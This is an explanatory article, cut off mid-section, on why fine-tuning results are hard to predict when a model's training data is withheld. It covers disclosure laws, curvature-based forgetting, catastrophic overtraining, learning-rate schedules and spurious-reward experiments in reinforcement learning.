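# Why fine-tuning outcomes are unpredictable when the original training data is unavailable

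## What is missing when a model comes without its training data?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as answering medical questions or writing code in a company's style. Organisations do this because training a model from scratch takes trillions of words of text and millions of dollars. Developers usually fine-tune a model that another organisation trained, and they usually never see the text it was trained on.

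The same fine-tuning recipe can improve one model and harm another. A model may gain the skill its developer wanted and lose several that nobody was checking, and the developer can seldom say why. Some of this unpredictability comes from the missing training data, but some would remain even if every document were public. Researchers have begun to separate the two, mostly by experimenting on the few models whose data anyone can download.

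### How a language model is trained

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine those probabilities. The models discussed here have billions of weights, and training consists of adjusting them.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, which measures its error. For ordinary text, the loss is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, one in a hundred adds 4.6, and certainty adds nothing. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text and computes the gradient g, which measures how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight increases. It then moves each weight w slightly in the direction that lowers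 the loss, replacing it with w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Developers vary the learning rate over the run according to a schedule. Most also use an optimiser such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight (one of recent gradients, one of their squares) and uses them to scale each step. The program periodically saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint.

Training proceeds in stages, and few developers describe theirs in full. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. It released Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe their training in *Olmo 3*. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and other crawled sources, with a large collection of academic PDFs. Mid-training used 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.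 A short third stage, of 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on model size, taught the models to handle long documents. These stages produced a base model, which the team then tuned on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on problems with checkable solutions. The main run for the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at a cost of $2.75 million at rental prices, excluding the research needed to develop the training method.

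The mid-training mixture also contained instructions and worked reasoning, which the team included to prepare the model for later tuning. A "base model" may therefore have been trained on more than raw text. A developer who downloads one from a laboratory that discloses less cannot tell how much of this preparation the model has already had.

Fine-tuning repeats the same process on a smaller scale. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs paired with the desired outputs, and the loss is higher when the model assigns those outputs lower probability. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces several attempts at a problem, a program scores each one (for example, by checking whether a number matches the correct answer or code passes its tests), and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. This method trains on the model's own attempts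 rather than example answers, so it has nothing to reinforce when the model never solves a problem.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, determines which numbers change during fine-tuning, and a developer can combine it with either kind of training. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds to it a product BA of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. With so few numbers to train, fine-tuning can run on a single machine.

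### Closed, open-weight and open-data models

How much a developer can see depends on what the original trainer released. The least open arrangement is a closed model with a fine-tuning service, such as OpenAI's. The developer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the developer uses the resulting model through an interface without ever holding the weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, judged such services very limited because they do not allow customised fine-tuning or close examination of a model's internals. They found 137 research papers that used closed models, and the researchers in those papers did little besides prompt the models.

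An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In the October lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists Meta's Llama and Muse, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. A developer who fine-tunes one of these models controls the process completely, including which weights change, how fast, and on what data, but the company that made the model keeps the original training data.

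Open-data models also release their training data. Lambert's examples are Marin, EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute's OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM. The Swiss model Apertus is another. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia releases a good amount of their data but not all of it.

*Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their finished versions across Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus. The developers of the OLMo and Apertus models had also released a checkpoint after each tuning stage, and this extra openness let the researchers see which stage produced the change.

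### What the developer does not receive

The most obvious thing missing is the training text itself, and a list of its sources would not replace it. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish a data pool, the cleaned text available for a stage, from a data mix, the tokens the model actually trained on, with some sources repeated and others reduced. Their pretraining pool held 9 trillion tokens and the mix about 6 trillion. For mid-training they drew 100 billion tokens from a pool of 2 trillion, so a full inventory of that pool would have described mostly text the model did not see at that stage. Two laboratories could train quite different models from the same pool by choosing different mixes.

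The download also has no record of the order in which the model was trained on its data, though developers tend to put mathematics, code and task-like text late. There may not even be a single order. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the team ran mid-training twice in parallel and merged the two sets of weights. A typical release also omits the full learning-rate schedule and the optimiser's running averages, so the fine-tuner restarts those averages from zero and picks a learning rate without knowing what rate the original run ended on.

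Many released models have also been through several rounds of fine-tuning already, and developers who adapt them sometimes can't get the version from before those rounds. Alibaba published no base version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, so anyone who adapts that model builds on Alibaba's fine-tuning, whatever it involved.

A developer fine-tuning a model would want the original training data for four purposes. They could check what the model has already seen, including any questions from the tests that will later be used to evaluate it (contamination). They could measure what fine-tuning made worse by running the model on a sample of the original text before and after. They could also mix old examples in with the new ones, a practice called replay, which can keep such losses small. And when the tuned model does something odd, they could look for the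 examples that caused it, which is the aim of training data attribution.

Before training Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, Ettinger and colleagues checked their practice problems against the pretraining and mid-training text and removed the overlap. They observe that all the leading open work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had until then used models with undisclosed data. Nobody outside the laboratories that trained those models can make the same check.

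### How common the gap is

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest edition, scored thirteen companies on whether they adequately disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it reports.

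The fall in scores is less dramatic than it looks. The project site for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26 and xAI at 14. Without the four newcomers, the remaining nine average about 49. For a fine-tuner, the current scores of companies that release weights matter more than the trend. Among these, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which are far more influential, average only 30.

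Downloads show the same trend. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the complete download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, from June 2020 to August 2025. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Part of the fall reflects a shift in popularity from small models for classifying and searching text, such as Google's BERT, to large generative models. But developers now fine-tune these large models, so the 2025 figure is the relevant one for them.

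In a September review, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases ships the data recipe that the accepted definition of open-source AI requires. Open-data models do exist, and Mozilla praises a Swiss one, but they are not the models that draw the most attention.

A developer who needs the training data can choose an open-data model, and doing so now sacrifices less performance than it used to. In the comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, while Qwen 3 of the same size scored 70.9. Olmo trailed on a coding test, 83.3 to 90.2, and by ten points on graduate-level science questions. But these are mid-sized models, and the largest open-weight releases are many times bigger.

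### Where the definition of open source draws the line

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. Its article *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), by Katie Steen-James, argues that having only the weights limits a user's ability to modify a model and prevents them from studying it fully. She writes that someone who wants to know why a model gave a certain output has "some insight with the weights" but cannot fully explain it. As an example of what full release allows, she cites a study of Olmo in which researchers inserted new facts into the training data and watched the model memorise and forget them.

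A permissive licence such as DeepSeek's lets a developer change the model, but it does not supply the information that would make the effects of a change easier to foresee. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's review carry a licence the Initiative approves, but adds that this does not mean they meet its definition of open source AI.

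The definition requires the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built it. Allowing an account instead is reasonable, since some data is private or belongs to others. For fine-tuning, though, an account is much less useful than the data. A developer could use a good account to learn roughly what the model was trained on, and perhaps to explain a behaviour in general terms, but not to replay the data, compute a loss on it, or search it for a particular test question. A model could therefore satisfy the definition while its fine-tuners still lack most of what they need.

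### What the law obliges providers to publish

California's Assembly Bill 2013 is one of two laws that now require some disclosure of training data. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to the Californian public. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its type and approximate amount, how it serves the system's purpose, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or cleaned it, when it was collected, and whether any of it is synthetic. Most of these topics are relevant to copyright or privacy. None covers the proportions of the data, its order, the training stages or overlap with tests.

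Orr (2026) writes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content. Orr finds early compliance with such rules vague and blames copyright litigation, which gives companies a reason to reveal as little as possible.

OpenAI has published a document in response to each law. Its California statement, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers all its systems in five short paragraphs and gives the size of their training data as "trillions of tokens". Its European document, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is longer and covers one model. The table compares the European document with the Olmo 3 release.

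| | GPT-6 Astra summary | Olmo 3 release |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | "More than 10 trillion tokens" | Up to 5.9 trillion in pretraining, with separate figures for later stages |
| Sources | Common Crawl by name; otherwise categories such as "legal and government resources" | The documents themselves |
| Proportions | None | The exact mix for each stage, and the pool behind it |
| Stages | Not separated | Data and checkpoints for each |
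| Synthetic text | Three generating models by name, without amounts | Included in the released datasets |

Some of this vagueness is OpenAI's choice. The form has a field for the most relevant domain names crawled, but the company listed kinds of website instead. The form also has a middle size band that runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and it has no field for the proportions of different kinds of data or the order of training. Even if a provider completed every field carefully, a fine-tuner would not know whether mathematics made up 1% or 20% of the data.

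Providers object that even this much gives away trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California over the law. In its complaint, quoted in Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI calls the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that datasets are valuable because rivals cannot see them. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that he accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown its own to be unusually sensitive. In his order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

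xAI appealed, and the court heard argument on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported no decision ten days later, so the duty still stands. xAI maintains that even a partial list of sources would show competitors what to collect. California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that the company has named no specific secret it would have to publish. A group of AI researchers has sided with the state, arguing, as MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) recounts, that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination among other things.

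The details that would help a fine-tuner most, the data mixture and the filtering, also have the most competitive value, and California defends its law partly by arguing that it does not require them. Even if the state wins outright, the summaries will probably stay about as general as they are now.

The law may also apply to fine-tuners. AB 2013 counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification when it materially changes what a system does, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify other firms' models to check whether the law covers them. The documentation must cover data "used by the developer", so on a natural reading, a company that adapts Qwen with ten thousand of its own examples would have to describe those examples but could say little about the trillions of tokens Qwen was originally trained on.

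## Why does a model's hidden training history affect fine-tuning?

The original training data affects a fine-tuning run only through the weights it produced, unless the developer mixes some of that data back in. Suppose two laboratories trained models on different text but happened to arrive at the same weights. Fine-tuning both models on the same examples, with the same optimiser and the same seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples), would produce identical models.

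The downloaded weights contain everything about the original training that affects the outcome of fine-tuning. The missing data therefore doesn't change the run itself, but without it the developer has fewer ways to predict, measure and explain the result. Nobody can tell by inspecting several billion weights which kinds of text the model will handle worse after a small change to them.

### Why equal changes do unequal damage

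A short calculation shows what the developer would need to know. Let L be the loss on the original training data, w the released weights and d the change that fine-tuning makes to them. For a small change,

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ d′Hd

Here g is the gradient of the old loss, and H is its curvature matrix, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If H is diagonal, d′Hd is the sum of each weight's curvature times the square of its change. Training pushes the weights towards a minimum of the old loss, where the gradient is close to zero. The middle term is then also close to zero, and the old loss rises by about ½ d′Hd.

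*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) derived forgetting this way, assuming that the earlier training had run until its gradient reached zero. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) write the same quantity as half the squared distance the weights move, times the curvature in that direction. A developer can find the distance and direction exactly by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. But the curvature is an average over the old training examples, so computing it requires those examples.

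A linear model with two weights, both equal to 1, multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. It predicts 2 for the input (1, 1), but the developer wants 3. Gradient descent on that single example adds 0.5 to each weight, which is the smallest change that produces the desired prediction.

The model could have had either of two training histories. In the first, the old loss has curvature 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. For a squared-error loss, this means that the first input was usually large in the old data (around 3 in size) and the second small (around 0.3). The update raises the old loss by ½(10 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 1.2625. In the second history, both inputs were small and both curvatures are 0.1, so the update raises the old loss by ½(0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 0.025. The same update to the same weights therefore raises the old loss about 50 times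 as much in the first history as in the second.

The tuned model has the same weights, (1.5, 1.5), in both cases. The damage differs because the model was accurate on different inputs in each case before tuning, and a developer without the old data cannot tell which inputs those were. A developer who knew that the curvatures were 10 and 0.1 could have fitted the new example by changing the weights by about (0.01, 0.99) instead, which raises the old loss by only 0.05.

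The formula's gradient term may not vanish for real models, because pretraining on web text seldom runs all the way to a minimum and many released models have since been through other kinds of training. The developer can't compute g without the old data. The approximation is a good guide to small weight changes, but for large ones it may err in either direction. Watts and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured rise in loss after fine-tuning 60-million-parameter models on code. The predictions were close at low fine-tuning learning rates and mostly too high at large ones. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, however, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that large changes to their own small models did substantially more damage than the formula predicted.

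### Catastrophic overtraining

If curvature depends on how a laboratory trained its model, two versions of one model should respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues tested this with OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model for which the Allen Institute had released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They took six checkpoints, trained on about 0.04 trillion to 3.1 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions with preferred responses. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one that did best on AlpacaEval, which uses another language model to compare the tuned model's answers with a reference model's. They averaged the results over three runs.

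Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval and about 2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its performance matched that of a fine-tuned checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the loss was only two or three per cent. The drop is still surprising because a developer would normally choose the latest checkpoint. The researchers saw a related pattern when they trained the model to answer questions about images. Image scores kept improving with longer pretraining, but some text abilities suffered more. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, later checkpoints ended up worse than earlier ones, which a developer who tested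 only the new skill would have missed.

### The noise test and the U-shaped curve

All six checkpoints in the OLMo-1B experiment came from one training run whose learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints had both seen more text and stopped at a lower learning rate. Either difference could have caused the trouble. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Each model had its own schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of training.

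Springer and colleagues first added random Gaussian noise to the models' weights, scaled in each layer to the size of that layer's weights before training. They then measured the change in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on web text that the models had not seen. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more the longer a model had trained, an effect they named progressive sensitivity.

The test is closely related to the curvature formula because, for a quadratic loss, random noise of strength λ raises the loss on average by ½λ² times the sum of the curvatures along all the weights. In the two-weight example those sums are 10.1 and 0.2, so the test would show the same fiftyfold difference as fine-tuning did. But measuring the loss still requires text like the original data.

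Longer training therefore lowers a model's loss before a disturbance but increases the harm the disturbance does. Early on, the improvement is larger, so the loss after the disturbance falls. Later, the improvement slows while sensitivity keeps growing, and the loss after the disturbance starts to rise. With more noise, this rise begins after fewer training tokens.

Springer and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss without noise by σ², but it also increases the loss added by noise by at least 2nγ²σ, where n is the number of input dimensions and γ is the size of the noise. When σ is large, the decrease outweighs the increase. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2nγ², learning any more of them raises the noisy network's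 total loss.

Unlike random noise, fine-tuning changes a model's weights to improve performance on a task, but it produced the same curve. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned all the checkpoints at the same, sufficiently high learning rate, perplexity on web text fell and then rose as the amount of pretraining increased. Perplexity on the new task sometimes did too.

A more realistic experiment used the best learning rate for each checkpoint, since developers do not normally fix the rate in advance. The outcome then depended on the task. As pretraining got longer, old abilities eventually declined after tuning on mathematics, code, sentiment and a small set of logical-inference questions. Performance on the new task declined for the inference questions and for a question-classification set. For other tasks, a smaller learning rate cancelled the extra sensitivity. If the best rate falls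 quickly as pretraining gets longer, performance does not suffer, but if the task needs large weight changes, some damage is unavoidable. Whether a checkpoint is "overtrained" therefore depends on the task it will be fine-tuned for.

### How far the effect extends

Springer and colleagues found no catastrophic overtraining in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo for budgets up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because larger models can train on more text before they become fragile. OLMo-1B began to decline after roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter, while the 7B model was trained on only about 430. Nobody has established that this ratio determines when decline begins, but if it does, the 7B model would need some 14 trillion tokens to reach the same point. That amount is not unusual; Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

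*Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024), another study of OLMo-1B, seems at first to contradict this. It also fine-tuned checkpoints from across pretraining, but found that later checkpoints gave better results on some tasks. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the base model did not visibly improve during pretraining, yet its later checkpoints did better after fine-tuning. The extra pretraining had taught the model something useful that testing the base model could not reveal.

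The two findings are more compatible than they seem. Sun and Dredze report that the gains stopped growing at around 424,000 training steps, or about 1.8 trillion tokens for this model, and Springer and colleagues observed the decline after 2.3 trillion. The studies also measured different things. Sun and Dredze looked at tasks the base model could not yet do, while much of the damage Springer and colleagues found was to abilities it already had.

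*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) independently found that longer pretraining can make language models more fragile, including OLMo checkpoints fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Its experiments slightly disturbed fine-tuning runs and measured the barrier of higher loss between the resulting models to see how far apart they had ended up. Small vision models, by contrast, became more stable with longer pretraining. For language models, longer pretraining could therefore also widen the variation between seeds.

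Size alone doesn't protect a model from forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 lost much of its earlier ability under some fine-tuning settings, though well-chosen settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no loss. A fragile starting model has a narrower range of safe settings, which the developer has to find by trial and error.

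### How the learning rate governs the effect

Work published in 2026 has shifted attention from the number of tokens to the learning rate, which limits how steep a valley of the loss the weights can settle in. Suppose the loss along one weight is ½hw², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, so a step of gradient descent at learning rate η replaces w with (1 − ηh)w. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and the weight leaves the valley. Training at a high learning rate can therefore settle only where the curvature is low. Almost all developers lower the rate near the end of pretraining because doing so improves the base model. Steeper valleys then become stable, and the weights can move into them.

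This account is exact only for plain gradient descent on a simple loss. Language models train on small batches with optimisers such as Adam, so they may behave differently. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) estimated the sharpness (overall curvature) of five models with public checkpoints by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed on pretraining text. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were trained with a learning rate that was constant for most of the run and then lowered. Their sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then climbed steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

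Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate drives overtraining more than the token count alone. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they did not train the models themselves. Results from Springer and colleagues' small models suggest that the decay is not the whole explanation. These models all finished at a learning rate of zero, but the ones trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. However, a longer schedule also spends more steps at low rates, so the decay could still explain some of the difference.

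The fine-tuning learning rate also matters, but in the opposite direction. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at different rates and compared them at points where they fitted the new data equally well. The models tuned at higher rates had lost more of their general ability. Larger steps bring diminishing returns in reducing the loss on the new data, while the shift in the model's internal representations grows roughly in proportion to step size. Reaching the same loss with larger steps therefore changes those representations more. A sharper starting model had the same effect as a higher fine-tuning rate, so a rate that was safe for one checkpoint can be harmful for a later one.

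Some of the forgetting caused by high learning rates is temporary. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that old knowledge appeared to collapse early in fine-tuning and partly recovered once the model had learned the new facts. A higher learning rate deepened the collapse, including the part that later reversed. A developer who stops a run partway through may therefore see more forgetting than if the run had finished.

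### Pretraining without the final decay

Researchers who train their own models can change only the learning rate schedule, which gives stronger evidence than comparing released checkpoints. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters under several schedules, including one that never lowered the learning rate. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same instruction data, searching for the best fine-tuning learning rate each time. The table gives the result for the model without decay minus the result for the best model with decay, so a positive number is bad for loss and good for benchmarks.

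| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Benchmarks before | Benchmarks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, pretraining only | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B, pretraining only | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, then mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

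In all six settings, the model that looked worse before fine-tuning scored higher afterward, though the gains are around one point and chance could account for any one of them. The 8B model that looked best after mid-training scored 2.5 points lower after fine-tuning than the one whose learning rate was never lowered. Yano and colleagues measured the curvature of the 1B models and found it two to three times higher in those trained with learning rate decay. Among the 1B models, higher curvature went with lower scores after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71), but they compared only a handful of schedules.

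Watts and colleagues reached a similar result with 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens. Lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of the run gave the best base model, but the best combination of learning the new task and keeping the old ability came from lowering it over only the last 5%, the shortest period they tried. Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model worse.

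### Other ways to make a model less fragile

Watts and colleagues also tried to reduce curvature directly, using a method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, the training program moves the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the weights from before the move. This steers training towards regions where the loss stays low even when the weights shift. In the 60-million-parameter models, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on the original data by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 without it, for the same loss on the new task. SAM models forgot less even when the base models had equal loss, so the benefit did not come from training more slowly. The weights moved about as far during fine-tuning with SAM as without it, but the loss curved less along the way.

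SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for each training step, so Watts and colleagues tested whether using it only near the end of training would be enough. They took a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and mid-trained it on another 50 billion, once with SAM and once with the standard method. The SAM version scored slightly lower before fine-tuning, 42.9 to 43.2. After fine-tuning, it had lost 31% less performance than the standard version on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. It showed no improvement on a music dataset, and Watts and colleagues do not know why.

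The method may not help with every optimiser. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) added sharpness-aware steps to a newer optimiser called Muon and tested forgetting in a 70-million-parameter model. The adjusted measure of forgetting fell only from 8.45% to 8.36%, less than the variation between runs.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, also matters. Most laboratories that publish their settings use a value of 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied it in models of up to 4 billion parameters and measured how well each model then learned new tasks. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. With shorter pretraining, the best value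 for fine-tuning was 1.0. Watts and colleagues, by contrast, mostly measured how well models retain what they have already learned. Laboratories can affect both learning and retention through settings they normally choose for the base model alone.

A fine-tuner who downloads the finished weights cannot change any of this. They can only control how fine-tuning moves the model away from those weights, which does affect the result. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints while shifting gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss, and found less damage from overtraining than with an abrupt switch. But that method uses pretraining examples, which most fine-tuners don't have.

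If developers published the training text, fine-tuners could measure a model's curvature and use methods like this one. They still wouldn't know the schedule, peak learning rate or weight decay. The scores published with a model are a poor substitute for the text or these settings. In several of these experiments, the base model with the better scores was the worse one to fine-tune.

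## Why can the same training recipe improve one model and not another?

Curvature helps explain why the same update damages one model more than another. Models also differ in how much they gain from training, and the clearest evidence comes from a dispute over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In 2025, researchers replaced the rewards with coin tosses. One family of models still improved greatly, while others gained little or got worse. Several groups have since tried to explain the difference, and most of their explanations depend on what the models learned before fine-tuning.

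### How group-relative training scores answers

Most of these experiments used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, it compares a group of the model's answers with one another. An answer with reward r, normally 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, gets an advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here m is the mean reward of the group and s is its standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each answer. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

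Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about which answers are right. For every pattern of tosses, the reversed pattern is equally likely and produces the opposite update, so the updates cancel on average. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reject the explanation that a usually correct model benefits because most of the answers rewarded by chance are right. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too.

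### What happened with random rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, and assigning rewards by coin toss added 21.4. Rewarding the model for matching an answer known to be wrong added 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in the requested format added 13.8.

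The same rewards rarely helped models from other families. OLMo 2's performance barely changed unless the rewards reflected correct answers, and Llama models often got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that need very little supervision. One rewards agreement with the model's own most common answer, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on others. A researcher who had tested either method only on Qwen would have recommended it for other models, where it usually fails.

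The gains from poor rewards also shrank on newer questions. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rewards assigned by coin toss added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 questions, which appeared after the developers had collected the models' training data, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The competition has only 30 questions, so a few points equal about one problem.

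### Habits from earlier training

Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did before training and other models did not. They found that 65% of its answers contained Python code, although the model could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 61% of these answers right, compared with 28% of its answers in ordinary language. When the model was trained with random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model had switched from ordinary language to code.

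Other models did worse when they wrote code. A supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of the rest. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose relative of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was also more accurate without code, and almost all of its improvement came from problems where it stopped using code. When the researchers made every answer begin by announcing a solution in Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose 15 points and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell nearly 22.

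This largely explains why one recipe has opposite effects. If training strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, the result depends on whether that habit helps. For example, the tuned OLMo model got worse when rewarded for its answer format, but gained 8.9 points when the researchers gave the same reward only to answers without Python. They suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned its habit from worked solutions containing code in its pretraining text.

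### Clipping

Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping strengthens a model's existing habits even when the rewards are random. GRPO can make several updates from one batch of answers, and for each token it computes the ratio of the current probability to the probability when the model generated the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band, typically from 0.8 to 1.2. Above 1.2, rewards no longer push the ratio up, but penalties still push it down. Below 0.8, penalties no longer push it down, but rewards still push it up.

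With random rewards, clipping therefore tends to pull tokens back towards the band from either side, but very probable tokens can only leave it at the bottom. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. To pass the upper limit, it would need a probability above 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping can only correct it upwards. A token at 0.5 can rise above 0.6 or fall below 0.4, so clipping can correct it in either direction. Over many updates, this makes the model more likely to do what it already did most of the time.

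Shao and colleagues tested the effect of clipping by removing it in three ways. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise in accuracy and use of code seen with clipping over 650 training steps. However, further runs without clipping varied greatly from seed to seed, and some improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated an upper limit on the clipping effect and concluded that it is too small to provide a useful training signal. They agree that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, but found that less variety does not by itself improve accuracy. Experiments on OLMo 2 by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also suggest that clipping is not necessary for gains. In one set of 55 runs, no token left the band, yet 5 of the 15 random-reward runs that used groups of four answers gained more than ten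 points. Clipping may still make such gains more reliable on Qwen, as Shao and colleagues' experiment suggests.

### A starting score that was too low

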